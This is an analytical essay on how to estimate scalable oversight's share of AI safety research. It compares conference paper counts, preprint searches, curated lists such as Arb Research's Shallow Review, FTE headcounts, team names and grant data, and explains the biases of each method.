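A conference paper describes research that was finished months earlier. Authors had to submit their ICLR 2026 papers by 24 September 2025, got decisions in January and presented in late April. The delay can be longer at ICML for work that is ready early. One of its 2026 papers, on how language models store facts, had been available as a preprint since October 2025, nine months before the conference. The "2026" row in the table therefore mostly covers research from 2025. If researchers moved into or out of oversight during 2026, most of the evidence will appear in the 2027 conferences.

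The delay matters most for agendas that are new or growing quickly. Control is both, which explains part of its very low count.

Rejection removes far more papers than delay does. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, so reviewers probably turned down two to four safety papers for every one in the data. This would distort oversight's share if reviewers were harder on some subdomains than others, which they may be. If researchers submitted equal numbers of oversight and interpretability papers, and reviewers accepted 20% of the oversight papers and 30% of the interpretability papers, interpretability would appear to get one and a half times as much effort. Reviewers may plausibly like oversight papers less because the experiments often use stand-ins for models that exceed their overseers. ICLR keeps rejected and withdrawn submissions public, so running the same classifier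 on them would show which subdomains lose the largest share of their papers there.

Much safety research is never submitted for peer review and appears instead as preprints, reports and blog posts. The project's researchers call this an important limitation. They suggest reading their results as a picture of how safety fits into mainstream AI research, not as a study of the safety field itself.

Control is again the clearest example of how conference counts can misstate the amount of work in an area. The conference data has nine control papers from eight years, while the 2025 edition of the Shallow Review, a curated list of safety research, has 22 under *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*. Conferences have accepted 18 oversight papers for every control paper, but this ratio doesn't show that 18 times as much work went into oversight.

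Counting only conference papers also misses oversight work posted on forums. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* page includes an April 2025 post on testing how robust oversight is when models have an incentive to cheat, and a February 2026 post on the safety of drawing out a model's knowledge without human labels. Some posts there link to a paper, so adding forum posts to conference papers would count some projects twice. The page also includes a post that may not count as oversight research, about a Grok chatbot that asked for a new name.

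It is hard to tell whether all this makes oversight's 7% too high or too low. Leaving out control reports raises the figure, and leaving out interpretability researchers' many informal notes, such as the Circuits Updates that caused trouble for Delaney and colleagues, would raise it further. Missing oversight posts lower it. Venue bias probably makes oversight look larger relative to control, but I would not assume it does so relative to interpretability.

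### Who writes the papers

The project also searched the full text of the safety papers for a curated list of safety organizations, fellowship programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a confirmed connection. The share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of the 954 that the project could retrieve in 2026, or 16%. These figures are lower bounds, because the project estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

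MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, led 48 of the papers with a connection, the most of any organization, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The classifier applied a looser standard when crediting non-corporate organizations, which the project warns inflates Mila's total. Companies rank highest when any affiliation counts, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The funder Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute.

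Most of the recent growth came from people outside the organizations that funders normally think of as the safety field. Their choice of topics largely determines the totals, and it may differ from that of researchers inside those organizations. For example, work on attacks and defences has clear success rates and needs little more than access to a model, which probably makes it attractive to a university group with a conference deadline.

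The published summary does not divide the subdomains by organization, and the pooled share can hide a big difference between dedicated safety organizations and everyone else. If oversight made up 20% of the 150 papers connected to those organizations in 2026 and 5% of the other 804, its overall share would be 7.4%, almost the same as the current figure.

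## Preprint searches and curated lists of research

Conference counts leave out preprints, reports and forum posts. Nobody keeps an official register of these, so anyone who wants to count them must first build a corpus, the set of documents to be counted. People have done this by searching for keywords, following citations from known papers, and compiling lists by hand. The choice of method can make oversight's share of the research look larger or smaller, even before the documents are classified.

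### Searching by keyword

The 2026 genealogy of AI safety, which supplied the RLHF counts in the previous section, searched arXiv for 23 topics. For each topic, its author chose a set of synonyms, searched titles and abstracts in certain arXiv subject categories for any of them, and counted the matches by submission date. A separate search combined safety phrases into a single query, so a paper that matched several of them was counted only once. The author considers this combined count the reliable one for the field as a whole.

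| Year | Combined safety corpus | Interpretability search | RLHF search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 25 |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 43 |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 275 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 1,777 |

The combined corpus grew almost elevenfold in four years, so oversight research had to grow elevenfold just to keep its share.

The genealogy shows oversight preprints only in charts and gives no yearly numbers in its text. It reports that oversight received more grant money than its paper count would predict. Each count links to the search behind it, so anyone can rerun the oversight query or change its wording.

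The counts depend heavily on how the search query is worded. The first interpretability query included the bare word "interpretability", which matched papers from all over machine learning. The author replaced it with narrower terms, such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders" (a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler parts), and the count fell severalfold. If it fell fivefold, the old query would have returned about 3,300 papers for 2025, which is 33 times the 100 papers on oversight. The new query returns less than seven times as many papers as there are on oversight.

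The narrower query removes irrelevant papers, but it probably also misses papers that study what a model computes without using any of the chosen terms.

A search for "scalable oversight" should return fairly little unrelated work, since few people use the phrase for anything else, but it misses the many oversight papers that don't use it. Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight", and a paper on debate may mention only debate. Searching for "debate" would bring in papers about politics. The genealogy's author also warns that phrases like "scalable oversight" turn up on arXiv later than the work they describe. A keyword count is therefore likely to be too low for the early years, which makes later growth look steeper than it was. Searches for control research return more unrelated work. The author lists "AI control" among the phrases with this problem, and a paper on using AI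 to control a power grid could match it.

Counts from overlapping searches cannot simply be added. A 2025 paper called *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* would match a search for debate and another for weak-to-strong generalization. The correct total for two searches is

papers matching A or B = papers matching A + papers matching B − papers matching both.

If 60 papers matched "debate", 50 matched "weak-to-strong" and 20 matched both, adding the two counts would give 110 oversight papers when there were only 90. With 23 topics, there are many more overlaps. In the genealogy, constitutional AI is part of RLHF, activation steering (changing a model's behaviour by editing its internal activity) is part of interpretability, and a broad "alignment" topic covers everything.

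Dividing a topic's count by the combined corpus is also risky, because the topic searches use their own phrases and can find papers outside that corpus. For RLHF in 2025, the result would be 47% (1,777 divided by 3,813). But many of those 1,777 papers probably contain no safety phrase, since RLHF has become standard practice, and they would be missing from the 3,813. Measuring oversight's share correctly requires running the oversight search within the combined corpus, so that every paper counted is also in the total.

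### Following citations

A citation search doesn't depend on authors using the right phrase. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that a former quantitative trader built while learning about the field. The trader asked Claude to find as many safety papers as it could and added existing lists, which produced about 350 seed papers. The search then collected every paper that cited at least three of the seeds, about 8,000 in total. Claude read, summarized and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about AI safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers, several hundred more than the seeds and those 3,000 combined. Readers can submit missing papers, which may explain part of the difference.

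The author acknowledges that the result is biased towards the seeds, and the three-citation rule can magnify that bias. Suppose the seeds include 100 interpretability papers and 20 oversight papers, and a new paper has a 5% chance of citing each seed on its own topic and never cites the others. A new interpretability paper would have an 88% chance of citing at least three seeds, and a new oversight paper would have an 8% chance. With five times as many seeds on its topic, the interpretability paper would be almost twelve times as likely to enter the database.

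This example is deliberately harsh. Researchers in a small area tend to know its literature and may cite much of it. If oversight papers had a 20% chance of citing each oversight seed, 79% of them would qualify and most of the gap would disappear. The size of the bias depends on both the seeds and citation habits, and nobody seems to have measured either for oversight.

The rule also favours recent work, because a paper from 2020 can't cite a seed from 2023. The author expects the gaps to be worst for 2020 and 2021. A growth plot based on the database would therefore start from counts that are too low, especially for topics whose best-known papers came late.

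Work that isn't on arXiv is also underrepresented. An update to *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes plans to add posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and blogs, starting from an existing dataset of alignment research. Adding them could change the balance between topics considerably, since control and interpretability researchers publish a lot of informal work.

Anyone using the tags to calculate shares would need to check them first. One commenter complained that "adversarial robustness" was too coarse and should separate different kinds of attack. The author used two versions of Claude to read the papers, switching to a cheaper one after about 30% of the work, and the two may classify oversight papers differently. The author also suspects that most of the papers are not substantive and exist mainly to advance academic careers. If so, the share of papers on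 a topic would be a weak measure of useful effort even if every tag were correct.

### Lists compiled by hand

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* relies more on human judgment. It covers December 2024 to November 2025 and has about 800 links, chosen from more than 3,000 candidates. The candidates included arXiv papers that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", everything by about 120 safety researchers, and all posts on the Alignment Forum. A language model first filtered and sorted the links but left systematic gaps, so the team went through them again by hand. The team then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

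The review's closest top-level category to scalable oversight is "Make AI solve it", which contains five agendas. The output counts that Arb Research prints beside every agenda in the review add up to 772 listings.

| Group | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (14 agendas) | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations (12 agendas) | 183 | 24% |
| Make AI solve it (5 agendas) | 25 | 3% |
| Control (1 agenda) | 22 | 3% |
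| Everything else | 340 | 44% |

On this list, oversight and control are about the same size, whereas conferences accepted 18 oversight papers for every control paper. Interpretability is eight times as large as oversight on the list and four times as large at the conferences.

The listings include repeats because Arb Research lets a work appear under every agenda it fits. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* appears twice in the oversight group. Interpretability and evaluations each contain at least ten repeats. Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models, appears three times under evaluations, twice in the same agenda. Removing these repeats leaves 24 works in oversight, 192 in interpretability and 173 in evaluations, which barely changes the groups' relative sizes.

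Whether the works in the group are really about oversight matters more. The 25 listings break down as follows:

- debate, 6
- weak-to-strong generalization, 4
- "supervising AIs improving AIs", 8
- "AI explanations of AIs", 5
- training models to describe their own internals, 2 (though three titles appear there)

The last two agendas are closer to interpretability. One builds tools that explain what happens inside a model, and the other trains a model to predict what such tools would find. "Supervising AIs improving AIs" includes a paper on recursive self-critique, which clearly fits the narrow definition, but also a talk on automating alignment research and a paper on minimum precautions for AI systems that develop other AI systems. Without the two interpretability-like agendas, three loosely related works and the repeat, the group has about 14 listings, or 1.8% of the total.

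Some oversight research is listed under other agendas. One, called "black-box make-AI-solve-it", has 12 works, and six of them, mostly on debate, are already in the main group. The other six include a paper on weak-to-strong generalization that belongs in any narrow count. Adding all six to the main group gives oversight 30 works, a share of 3.9%. Another 17 listings are on monitoring models' written reasoning, which Arb Research describes as partly intended to make oversight more robust. Counting them as oversight would bring the share to about 6%, while counting them as control would make control clearly larger than oversight.

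These figures are of little use for measuring the share under the broad definition. The review lists only 16 outputs on adjusting a model after its initial training, while the genealogy's search found 1,777 RLHF preprints in 2025. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff do this kind of work, and the review heads every list "Some outputs", so the 16 are examples rather than a full count.

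The narrow count is probably incomplete as well. If oversight made up 7% of the 744 safety papers that the main conferences accepted in 2025, they accepted about 52 oversight papers, more than twice the 24 works in the review's main group. The same calculation gives about 210 interpretability papers, close to the review's 192, so the review seems to underrepresent oversight relative to the conference count. The conference classifier may have used a looser definition, or the review may list some oversight papers under other agendas. For instance, the review groups a paper on label refinement under weak supervision with ordinary post-training work.

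A keyword search would miss much of the group too. The phrase "scalable oversight" appears in the titles of five of the works listed there. Searching abstracts would find more, but it would still miss forum posts, which preprint servers don't host. Arb Research also searched arXiv for "alignment" and had to discard papers on sequence indexing, which use the word in a different sense.

### Errors in the list, and changes between editions

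Soon after publication, a reader reported that three titles in the review did not exist. They were listed as research by AE Studio, a company with its own alignment agenda, and their links led to real papers with different titles. A critique listed in the same entry also seemed to be made up, and its link was an obvious placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had produced the errors and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. The review now lists the three real titles.

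The mistake would not have affected the output counts, because there were three papers, but it would have affected anyone who sorted the works by title, as some of the company counts did. Smaller inconsistencies remain, such as the first author of a paper on inoculation prompting, which means training a model by asking it to misbehave so that it won't do so later. The first author is Nevan Wichers in one list and Said Boulite in another.

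Comparing the three annual editions is an unreliable way to tell whether oversight grew or shrank. The editions have about 200 links for 2023, 300 for 2024 and 800 for 2025, and Arb Research says the number rose partly because the team looked harder. The team spent about an hour on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, half as long as in the 2025 edition. The genealogy's corpus grew by 74% from 2024 to 2025. At that rate 300 links would have become about 520, so much of the increase to 800 probably reflects more thorough searching.

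The sorting rules also changed. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, placed each piece of work in one cluster, while the latest edition allows several. An agenda that overlaps with others, as oversight does, can gain listings from that change alone. The 2025 team also replaced the old top-level division between "control" and "understanding" with one between black-box and white-box methods. Comparing shares across editions would require re-sorting all three sets of links under the same rules.

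### How the size of the corpus changes the share

The largest attempt to count safety research found many more papers than even the genealogy's 3,813 for 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project that works with analysts at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to find safety articles in a database of hundreds of millions of academic works. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research.

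That averages 7,500 a year, and the 2023 total must have been higher, since output more than quadrupled over the period. The genealogy has 890 papers for 2023. If 50 papers that year were about oversight, they would make up 5.6% of the genealogy's total and less than 0.7% of ETO's.

The table applies the same test to each corpus, using 100 oversight papers. Because the corpora cover different periods, the table shows only how much the choice of denominator affects the share. It does not estimate oversight's real share.

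| Corpus | Period | Documents | Share that 100 papers would make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arb Research's list | Dec 2024–Nov 2025 | 772 listings | 13% |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.3% |
| Genealogy's combined search | 2025 | 3,813 | 2.6% |
| Citation database | since 2020 | nearly 4,000 | 2.5% |
| ETO's safety articles | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 0.2% |

ETO's corpus is so large mainly because it defines safety broadly. It counts research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes alignment and monitoring, but also explainability, bias, user training and the robustness of any AI system to noisy data. A paper on helping a medical scanner handle blurred images could qualify. The definition is far too broad to supply the denominator for a share of alignment research, though it is sensible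 for tracking AI as a whole.

The same definition leaves out some work that a count of oversight research should include. It normally excludes research agendas, and it is less likely to include articles that mainly reframe a problem or set questions for later research. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction" (Leike et al., 2018), which proposed recursive reward modelling, might not qualify. Such papers have been especially common in oversight research because for years few models were capable enough to test the proposals on.

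It would also be hard to pick oversight papers out of ETO's corpus with another classifier. To build its safety classifier, ETO had staff label a sample of articles, then wrote simple rules that imitated their judgments. Each rule had to be right at least 74% of the time when it flagged an article. ETO used the rules to label a much larger set of articles and trained the final model on that set. ETO warns that the model sometimes flags articles that are not about safety. Even rare mistakes would be a serious problem for a topic as small as oversight. A classifier that wrongly labelled 1% of the 45,000 articles as oversight would add 450 false papers, almost three times the 164 oversight papers in the conference data.

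## Counting researchers and teams

Counting people should measure effort better than counting documents, since one paper may take a week of work and another two years. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work or the same amount split among several part-time workers. Employers rarely disclose how many people work on each agenda, so most published headcounts are outsiders' guesses.

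### A headcount of the whole field

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese (not the McAleese of the critic-model paper) tried to count everyone working in the field. He found organizations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites. Ryan Kidd of the MATS fellowship programme shared more data. McAleese looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then estimated its headcount with what he calls "an intuitive guess". He gave each organization a single category.

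The first version had 620 FTEs at active technical organizations. A reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs short research sprints, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The corrected version lists it once, with 30, and has a total of 604. (The total fell by 16 rather than 20 because the first one was four short of the sum of its own rows.)

McAleese shows the split by category only in charts, but adding up the corrected rows gives the figures.

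| Category | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| LLM safety | 82 | 14% |
| RL safety | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Control | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
| Nine smaller categories | 38 | 6% |

LLM safety covers work on large language models, and RL safety covers work on reinforcement learning. McAleese's summary lists LLM safety among the three largest categories by FTEs, but his rows show more FTEs for evaluations than for LLM safety.

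The table has no row for scalable oversight because the dataset has no such category. McAleese mentions it as an example of miscellaneous research, along with adversarial robustness and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). The table therefore implies zero for oversight only because of how the research is labelled, and *The Guardrail*'s ten areas would give zero for the same reason.

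It is hard to say how many of the 190 miscellaneous FTEs work on oversight. At least 78 of them are at MATS, Apart Research, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mostly train or host other researchers. The largest research group in the category is Google DeepMind's, with 30 FTEs, and it has an oversight team.

### One label for each organization

McAleese counts 40 people at Anthropic and puts them all under interpretability. Anthropic's well-known interpretability team is one of 13 safety teams that Arb Research lists at the company. Others work on control, alignment evaluations and what Anthropic calls "scalable alignment". Moving all 40 people out of interpretability would cut the interpretability total from 122 to 82 and its share from 20% to 14%.

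The correct count of Anthropic's interpretability researchers is between 0 and 40, so the total of 82 is too low if the rest of the table is correct. The total also leaves out interpretability researchers at organizations with other labels. The table puts Google DeepMind's interpretability team in the miscellaneous category and EleutherAI, which builds interpretability tools, under LLM safety. The true total could be above 122.

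The count of 100 FTEs for evaluations has the same problem. Half are at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the rest are at METR and Apollo Research. AISI runs evaluations, but Arb Research also lists it under debate and control.

The single label makes it hard to count oversight researchers, who could be in the miscellaneous category, under LLM safety, or among the people at Anthropic and AISI. Those groups total 362 FTEs, so the dataset alone is compatible with any share from 0% to 60%. The upper figure is implausible, but modest assumptions are enough to change the ranking. If oversight took up a quarter of Anthropic's 40 FTEs, a fifth of Google DeepMind's 30 and a tenth of AISI's 50, it would have 21 FTEs, or 3.5% of the total, almost twice the table's figure for control.

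Those fractions are invented, but it is clear enough that giving each organization one label favours agendas that have organizations of their own. Interpretability has the startup Goodfire, with 29 FTEs, the research lab Transluce, with 15, and seven smaller groups. Ten of control's 11 FTEs are at Redwood Research. People who work on oversight tend to be at companies and institutes that pursue several agendas at once, where a single label doesn't show their work on oversight.

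The dataset also shows change poorly. McAleese assumes that each organization has always had its current number of staff, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought the resulting estimate of about 50 FTEs for that year was too high, and McAleese agreed. Category totals likewise change only when an organization opens or closes, so the dataset would not show it if Google DeepMind moved half its safety researchers from oversight to control.

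### Missing people

Individual entries are also uncertain. A researcher at CHAI commented that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 in the table. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.

The dataset differs more from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. The review gives 25 FTEs for FAR.AI, while McAleese gives 15 a year later. The review puts the Center for AI Safety at 10 to 50, and McAleese puts its technical staff at five. The review also reports a figure of 80 for OpenAI's safety systems group, while McAleese gives 15 for the whole company. The review adds that the 80 included many people working on preventing bad language and copyright violations. McAleese tried to count only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, so both numbers could be reasonable.

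These errors affect the shares less than the labels do. Accepting both readers' corrections would raise the total from 604 to 622 but leave interpretability's share at 20%. Relabelling Anthropic changes that share by almost seven percentage points.

The CHAI researcher objected mainly that the dataset counts people at AI safety organizations rather than people working on AI safety. It misses academics who don't call their work AI safety, as well as several Chinese groups that do. McAleese accepted this objection, and the conference data supports it. Only about 16% of the safety papers from 2026 had a confirmed connection to a known safety organization, programme or funder.

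Another reader noticed that the estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 FTEs in McAleese's earlier count to over 100 in this one. The reader suggested that if that pattern continues, the current total could be too low by 50% to 100%, which would put the real number at roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organizations but had also changed his assumption about how they grow, so part of the revision comes from the new assumption.

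Adding the people missing from the dataset would change oversight's share only if they spend a different fraction of their time on it than the people already counted, no matter how many are missing. For example, if oversight had 5% of the dataset's 604 FTEs and 2% of another 604 FTEs elsewhere, its overall share would be 3.5%.

The denominator also depends on whether it includes people who work on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese counts about 500 of them separately. Adding them would lower interpretability's share from 20% to 11%, and oversight's by the same proportion.

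McAleese's figures date from September 2025. He fitted a growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff, and Arb Research gives about 20% for the field. At 21%, the 604 FTEs would reach about 770 by December 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and McAleese's previous model predicted 484 for 2025, 20% below his later count. A growth rate for the whole field also does not show how the new people divide among agendas.

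### Estimates for each agenda

The three editions of the Shallow Review estimate FTEs by agenda instead of by organization, which is closer to what is needed to calculate scalable oversight's share. The question marks in the table are the reviewers' own.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | not listed | 10–50 | 2–20 |
| Debate (mainly at Google DeepMind) | ? | ? | no figure |
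| Oversight research at Anthropic and New York University | ? | ? | not listed |
| OpenAI's automated alignment research | 30? | 10–50 | not listed |
| Supervising AIs improving AIs | 2 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| AI explanations of AIs | not listed | 6 | 15–30 |
| Training models to describe their own internals | not listed | not listed | 2–20 |
| Control | 10? | 9 | 5–50 |
| Monitoring written reasoning | ? | 1 | 10–100 |
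| Ordinary post-training | about 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 500 |

The published ranges are too wide to rank the agendas. For 2025, they are consistent with weak-to-strong generalization having four times as many FTEs as control (20 versus five) or one twenty-fifth as many (two versus 50).

A smaller difference is more likely, because the same team produced both estimates in the same way and may well have erred in the same direction on both. At the bottom, middle and top of the two ranges, control has two and a half times as many people as weak-to-strong generalization. Control is therefore probably the larger agenda of the two, but weak-to-strong generalization is only one part of oversight.

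The biggest gap in the table is debate, which has no figure in any edition, even though Arb Research names researchers at Google DeepMind and AISI under debate in 2025 and lists papers by them. Adding up the column counts these researchers as zero. The two question marks for 2024 are just as serious, because they cover oversight research at two of the companies most likely to employ people to do it.

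An earlier overview, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, gives a 2022 figure of about 20 to 25 FTEs for DeepMind's alignment and scalable alignment teams combined. Only the scalable alignment team was an oversight team by name, so the number working on oversight was probably much smaller.

Weak-to-strong generalization and supervising AIs that improve AIs come closest to the narrow definition among the agendas with figures for 2025. Together they have 3 to 30 FTEs, or 0.5% to 5% of McAleese's 604. If debate had as many people as weak-to-strong generalization, the total would be 5 to 50 FTEs, or 0.8% to 8%. These percentages combine two sources that cover different populations, so they show only the rough size of the share.

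Under the broad definition, the share is much larger. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on ordinary post-training "in some sense". Almost none of them can be in McAleese's dataset, which has only 15 people at OpenAI. Adding 500 to both the oversight count and the total would give oversight at least 503 of 1,104 FTEs, or 46%. With the 2024 edition's figure of 1,000, the share would be at least 62%. It isn't known how much of those people's time counts as alignment research.

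### Counting the same person twice

Adding up the review's own estimates doesn't give a usable denominator, because Arb Research allows people to appear under several agendas. The lowest estimates for its 14 interpretability agendas add up to 384 FTEs, and those for its 12 evaluation agendas add up to 361. Together that makes 745, which is more than McAleese's total for the entire technical field. His figure for the two areas is 222.

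McAleese's undercount may explain some of the difference, but double counting probably explains a lot of it. The 2024 edition lists Nora Belrose of EleutherAI under interpretability, detecting anomalies in models' behaviour, and weak-to-strong generalization. If Belrose divided the year equally among the three, each agenda should get a third of an FTE, but a reviewer who counts names will add a whole FTE to each.

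Errors like this don't cancel out between agendas. If every interpretability researcher appeared under three interpretability agendas and every oversight researcher under one, adding the estimates would triple the interpretability headcount and leave the oversight headcount unchanged. Dividing an area into more agendas can inflate its headcount in the same way, and interpretability is divided into 14.

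The editions also define agendas differently. For control, the 2024 edition lists only people connected with Redwood Research and gives nine FTEs. The 2025 edition adds AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives 5 to 50. Some of that change must come from including more organizations. The estimate for monitoring written reasoning rose from one FTE to between 10 and 100, but the 2024 entry covered only a single proposal for keeping a model's reasoning honest.

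Some apparent changes may not be real. The number of people working on weak-to-strong generalization could have been 15 in both years, since that fits both the earlier estimate of 10–50 and the later one of 2–20. Post-training could have grown even though its estimate fell from "over 1,000" to "over 500", because both figures are minimums.

Researchers who know a group's size can easily improve these estimates. Alex Altair, who runs the small research group Dovetail, told the 2024 reviewers that their range of 1 to 10 should be 2, averaged over the year, and they changed it. McAleese lists 5 for Dovetail in 2025, which could reflect growth or a different way of counting part-time work.

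### Team names and author lists

Counting by team name avoids some of these problems, because a team corresponds more closely to a research agenda than a whole company does. According to Arb Research, Google DeepMind has a team for amplified oversight, OpenAI has a group called Safety Oversight, and Anthropic has a team called Scalable Alignment under Jan Leike, who led the work on recursive reward modelling. This is good evidence that at least Google DeepMind and Anthropic do oversight research, and that people work in the category McAleese leaves out.

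Turning the team names into a share of staff is much harder, because a team of 30 and a team of three each count as one name. Amplified oversight is one of seven safety teams listed at Google DeepMind, and Scalable Alignment is one of 13 at Anthropic. Oversight would have 14% of the safety staff at Google DeepMind and 8% at Anthropic if each company's teams were all the same size, but there is no reason to think they are.

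Team names can also be misleading about what people do. Google DeepMind has a Loss of Control team that covers both control and alignment evaluations, and a team for automating alignment research that may well do some oversight. The name of OpenAI's Safety Oversight group could refer to research on supervising superhuman models or to monitoring the models customers already use. Company charts also go out of date. The 2025 list includes a Misalignment Research team at OpenAI that had not yet been formed. The 2024 edition said the name "Superalignment" was no longer in use but still estimated that 10 to 50 people worked on that agenda.

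Arb Research also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five big companies it profiles. This is only an upper limit, so a company with 3,000 employees could have 15 safety researchers or 149.

Author lists show who worked on a topic, but not how much time they spent on it. The Shallow Review's web page for weak-to-strong generalization gives full author lists for the four papers behind its estimate of 2 to 20 FTEs. The lists name 21 different people, who could account for the whole range. Their work would amount to 2.1 FTEs if each spent a tenth of the year on it, and about 20 if they did almost nothing else.

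Treating all 21 as oversight researchers would also be wrong. Joshua Engels, David Baek and Max Tegmark wrote one of the papers, on scaling laws for oversight, with Subhash Kantamneni. The 2024 edition lists Engels, Baek and Tegmark under interpretability, and McAleese gives Tegmark's group the same label. They fall under oversight in a count by paper but under interpretability in a count by organization, and both classifications are partly right.

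An author list can also leave out people, especially engineers, whose work made the experiments possible. AISI built Inspect, a framework for running safety evaluations, and teams with other agendas can use tools like it in their own experiments. Suppose four engineers support six oversight researchers and 18 interpretability researchers. Dividing the engineers in proportion to the researchers counts one toward oversight and three toward interpretability. If the oversight team needs half of the engineers' time, two should count toward oversight, but none will if all four are labelled "infrastructure".

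AI agents make headcounts even harder to interpret. Arb Research notes that its staff percentages don't count the AIs. An oversight team that uses models for most of its coding could do more research than a larger team that doesn't, even though it has a smaller share of FTEs.

### Job adverts and fellowships

Job adverts are public, recent and often specific about the work, so they might reveal a new agenda before it produces papers. But they measure hiring, while a share of effort depends on everyone already employed. Suppose an oversight team of 20 people advertises one job, and a new control team of four people advertises four. Oversight has 83% of the staff but 20% of the adverts, so counting adverts would suggest that control is the larger agenda when it is only growing faster.

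Job adverts need checking even as evidence of growth, because a company may hire five people from one advert or nobody, and a vacancy may replace someone who left. General titles such as "research engineer, alignment" don't distinguish oversight from interpretability, and large companies can move people after hiring them. Adverts are most useful when they name the team and its current size.

Fellowships have a similar bias towards newcomers. MATS gives new researchers a mentor and a project for a limited period, usually within a *stream*, a group of fellows working on related topics. The number of fellows in each stream depends partly on which mentors are available and what applicants want to learn. These counts could be a decent early sign of where the field is going, but they leave out experienced researchers at companies.

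Streams also combine agendas. If a hypothetical programme had 100 fellows and 30 were in a stream called "oversight and control", oversight's share of the fellows could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. Splitting the stream equally would give 15%, but the equal split is an assumption. Measuring the share would require classifying each project, which would raise the same disagreements about borderline cases as counting papers.

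Converting fellows into FTEs can lower the total a lot. If the 100 fellows each worked full-time for three months, they would count as 25 FTEs for the year. Some would probably take jobs at safety organizations afterwards, where a later headcount could include them again. The fellows' mentors often have jobs elsewhere and may already be in the count. McAleese lists MATS with 20 FTEs in the miscellaneous category, but he doesn't specify whether these are permanent staff, fellows or both.

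MATS's research output may be more informative than the names of its streams. Classifying the 48 conference papers that MATS led would show which subdomains fellows worked in, but only for projects that resulted in one.

The best evidence would come from team managers, who know what each person works on and could estimate how that person's time divides among oversight, control, interpretability and evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's company survey could include a question about staff time. Companies might refuse to answer, or describe ordinary product work as oversight, but even rough percentages would be more precise than a range of 2 to 20.

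## Following the money and the computing power

Funders often publish a grant's recipient and exact amount, and the amounts are mostly reliable. It is much harder to tell which agenda a grant is for, or whether the funder has paid it yet. These uncertainties reduce the advantage that grant data seems to have over an outsider's guess at the size of a team.

### How a grant becomes a data point

Before a grant can count towards an agenda, someone has to read its description and label it. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* describes a grant of $100,000 for Samet Oymak's work on AI control and scalable oversight. Sorting by title would credit the full amount to oversight, while sorting by description might credit only $50,000, assuming an even split between the two topics that may not match how Oymak divides the work.

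*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts Open Philanthropy's grants mostly by name alone. The sorting took a few hours, and the analysis says there are definitely errors.

General support is harder to classify, because it pays for whatever an organization decides to do. The 2026 genealogy of AI safety, which supplied some of the preprint counts, counts $32 million that Redwood Research received from 2021 to 2023 as funding for AI control. Redwood had a formal control agenda by 2023, but about $26.7 million of the money arrived before that year, so most of it predates the agenda.

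Multi-year awards are hard to assign to a single year. Open Philanthropy gave the Simon Institute, a think tank, $1,461,194 over two years, which could count as a single sum in the first year or as $730,597 in each. Counting the full sum in the first year can create a false trend. If an agenda's only grant is $4 million for four years from 2024, its funding appears to fall from $4 million in 2024 to nothing afterwards, even though the researchers are still working.

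Money for training researchers isn't tied to any research agenda when a funder awards it. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* says that MATS trains more than 100 people a year, and that graduates of MATS and similar programmes have contributed to interpretability, evaluations and work on loss of control. The genealogy puts such programmes under field-building, its largest category at $326.1 million.

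The same dollar can also be counted twice if one funder passes it to another. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, gives the example of Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's name since November 2025) donating to BlueDot, which makes grants of its own. Its author doesn't expect this to change the overall picture much, but double counting could still matter for oversight, where one duplicated grant might be a large part of the total.

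### What the genealogy's 79 grants contain

The genealogy lists $763.6 million in 79 itemized grants from 20 funders. About $577 million, or 76%, dates from 2022 or later. Governments account for $339 million.

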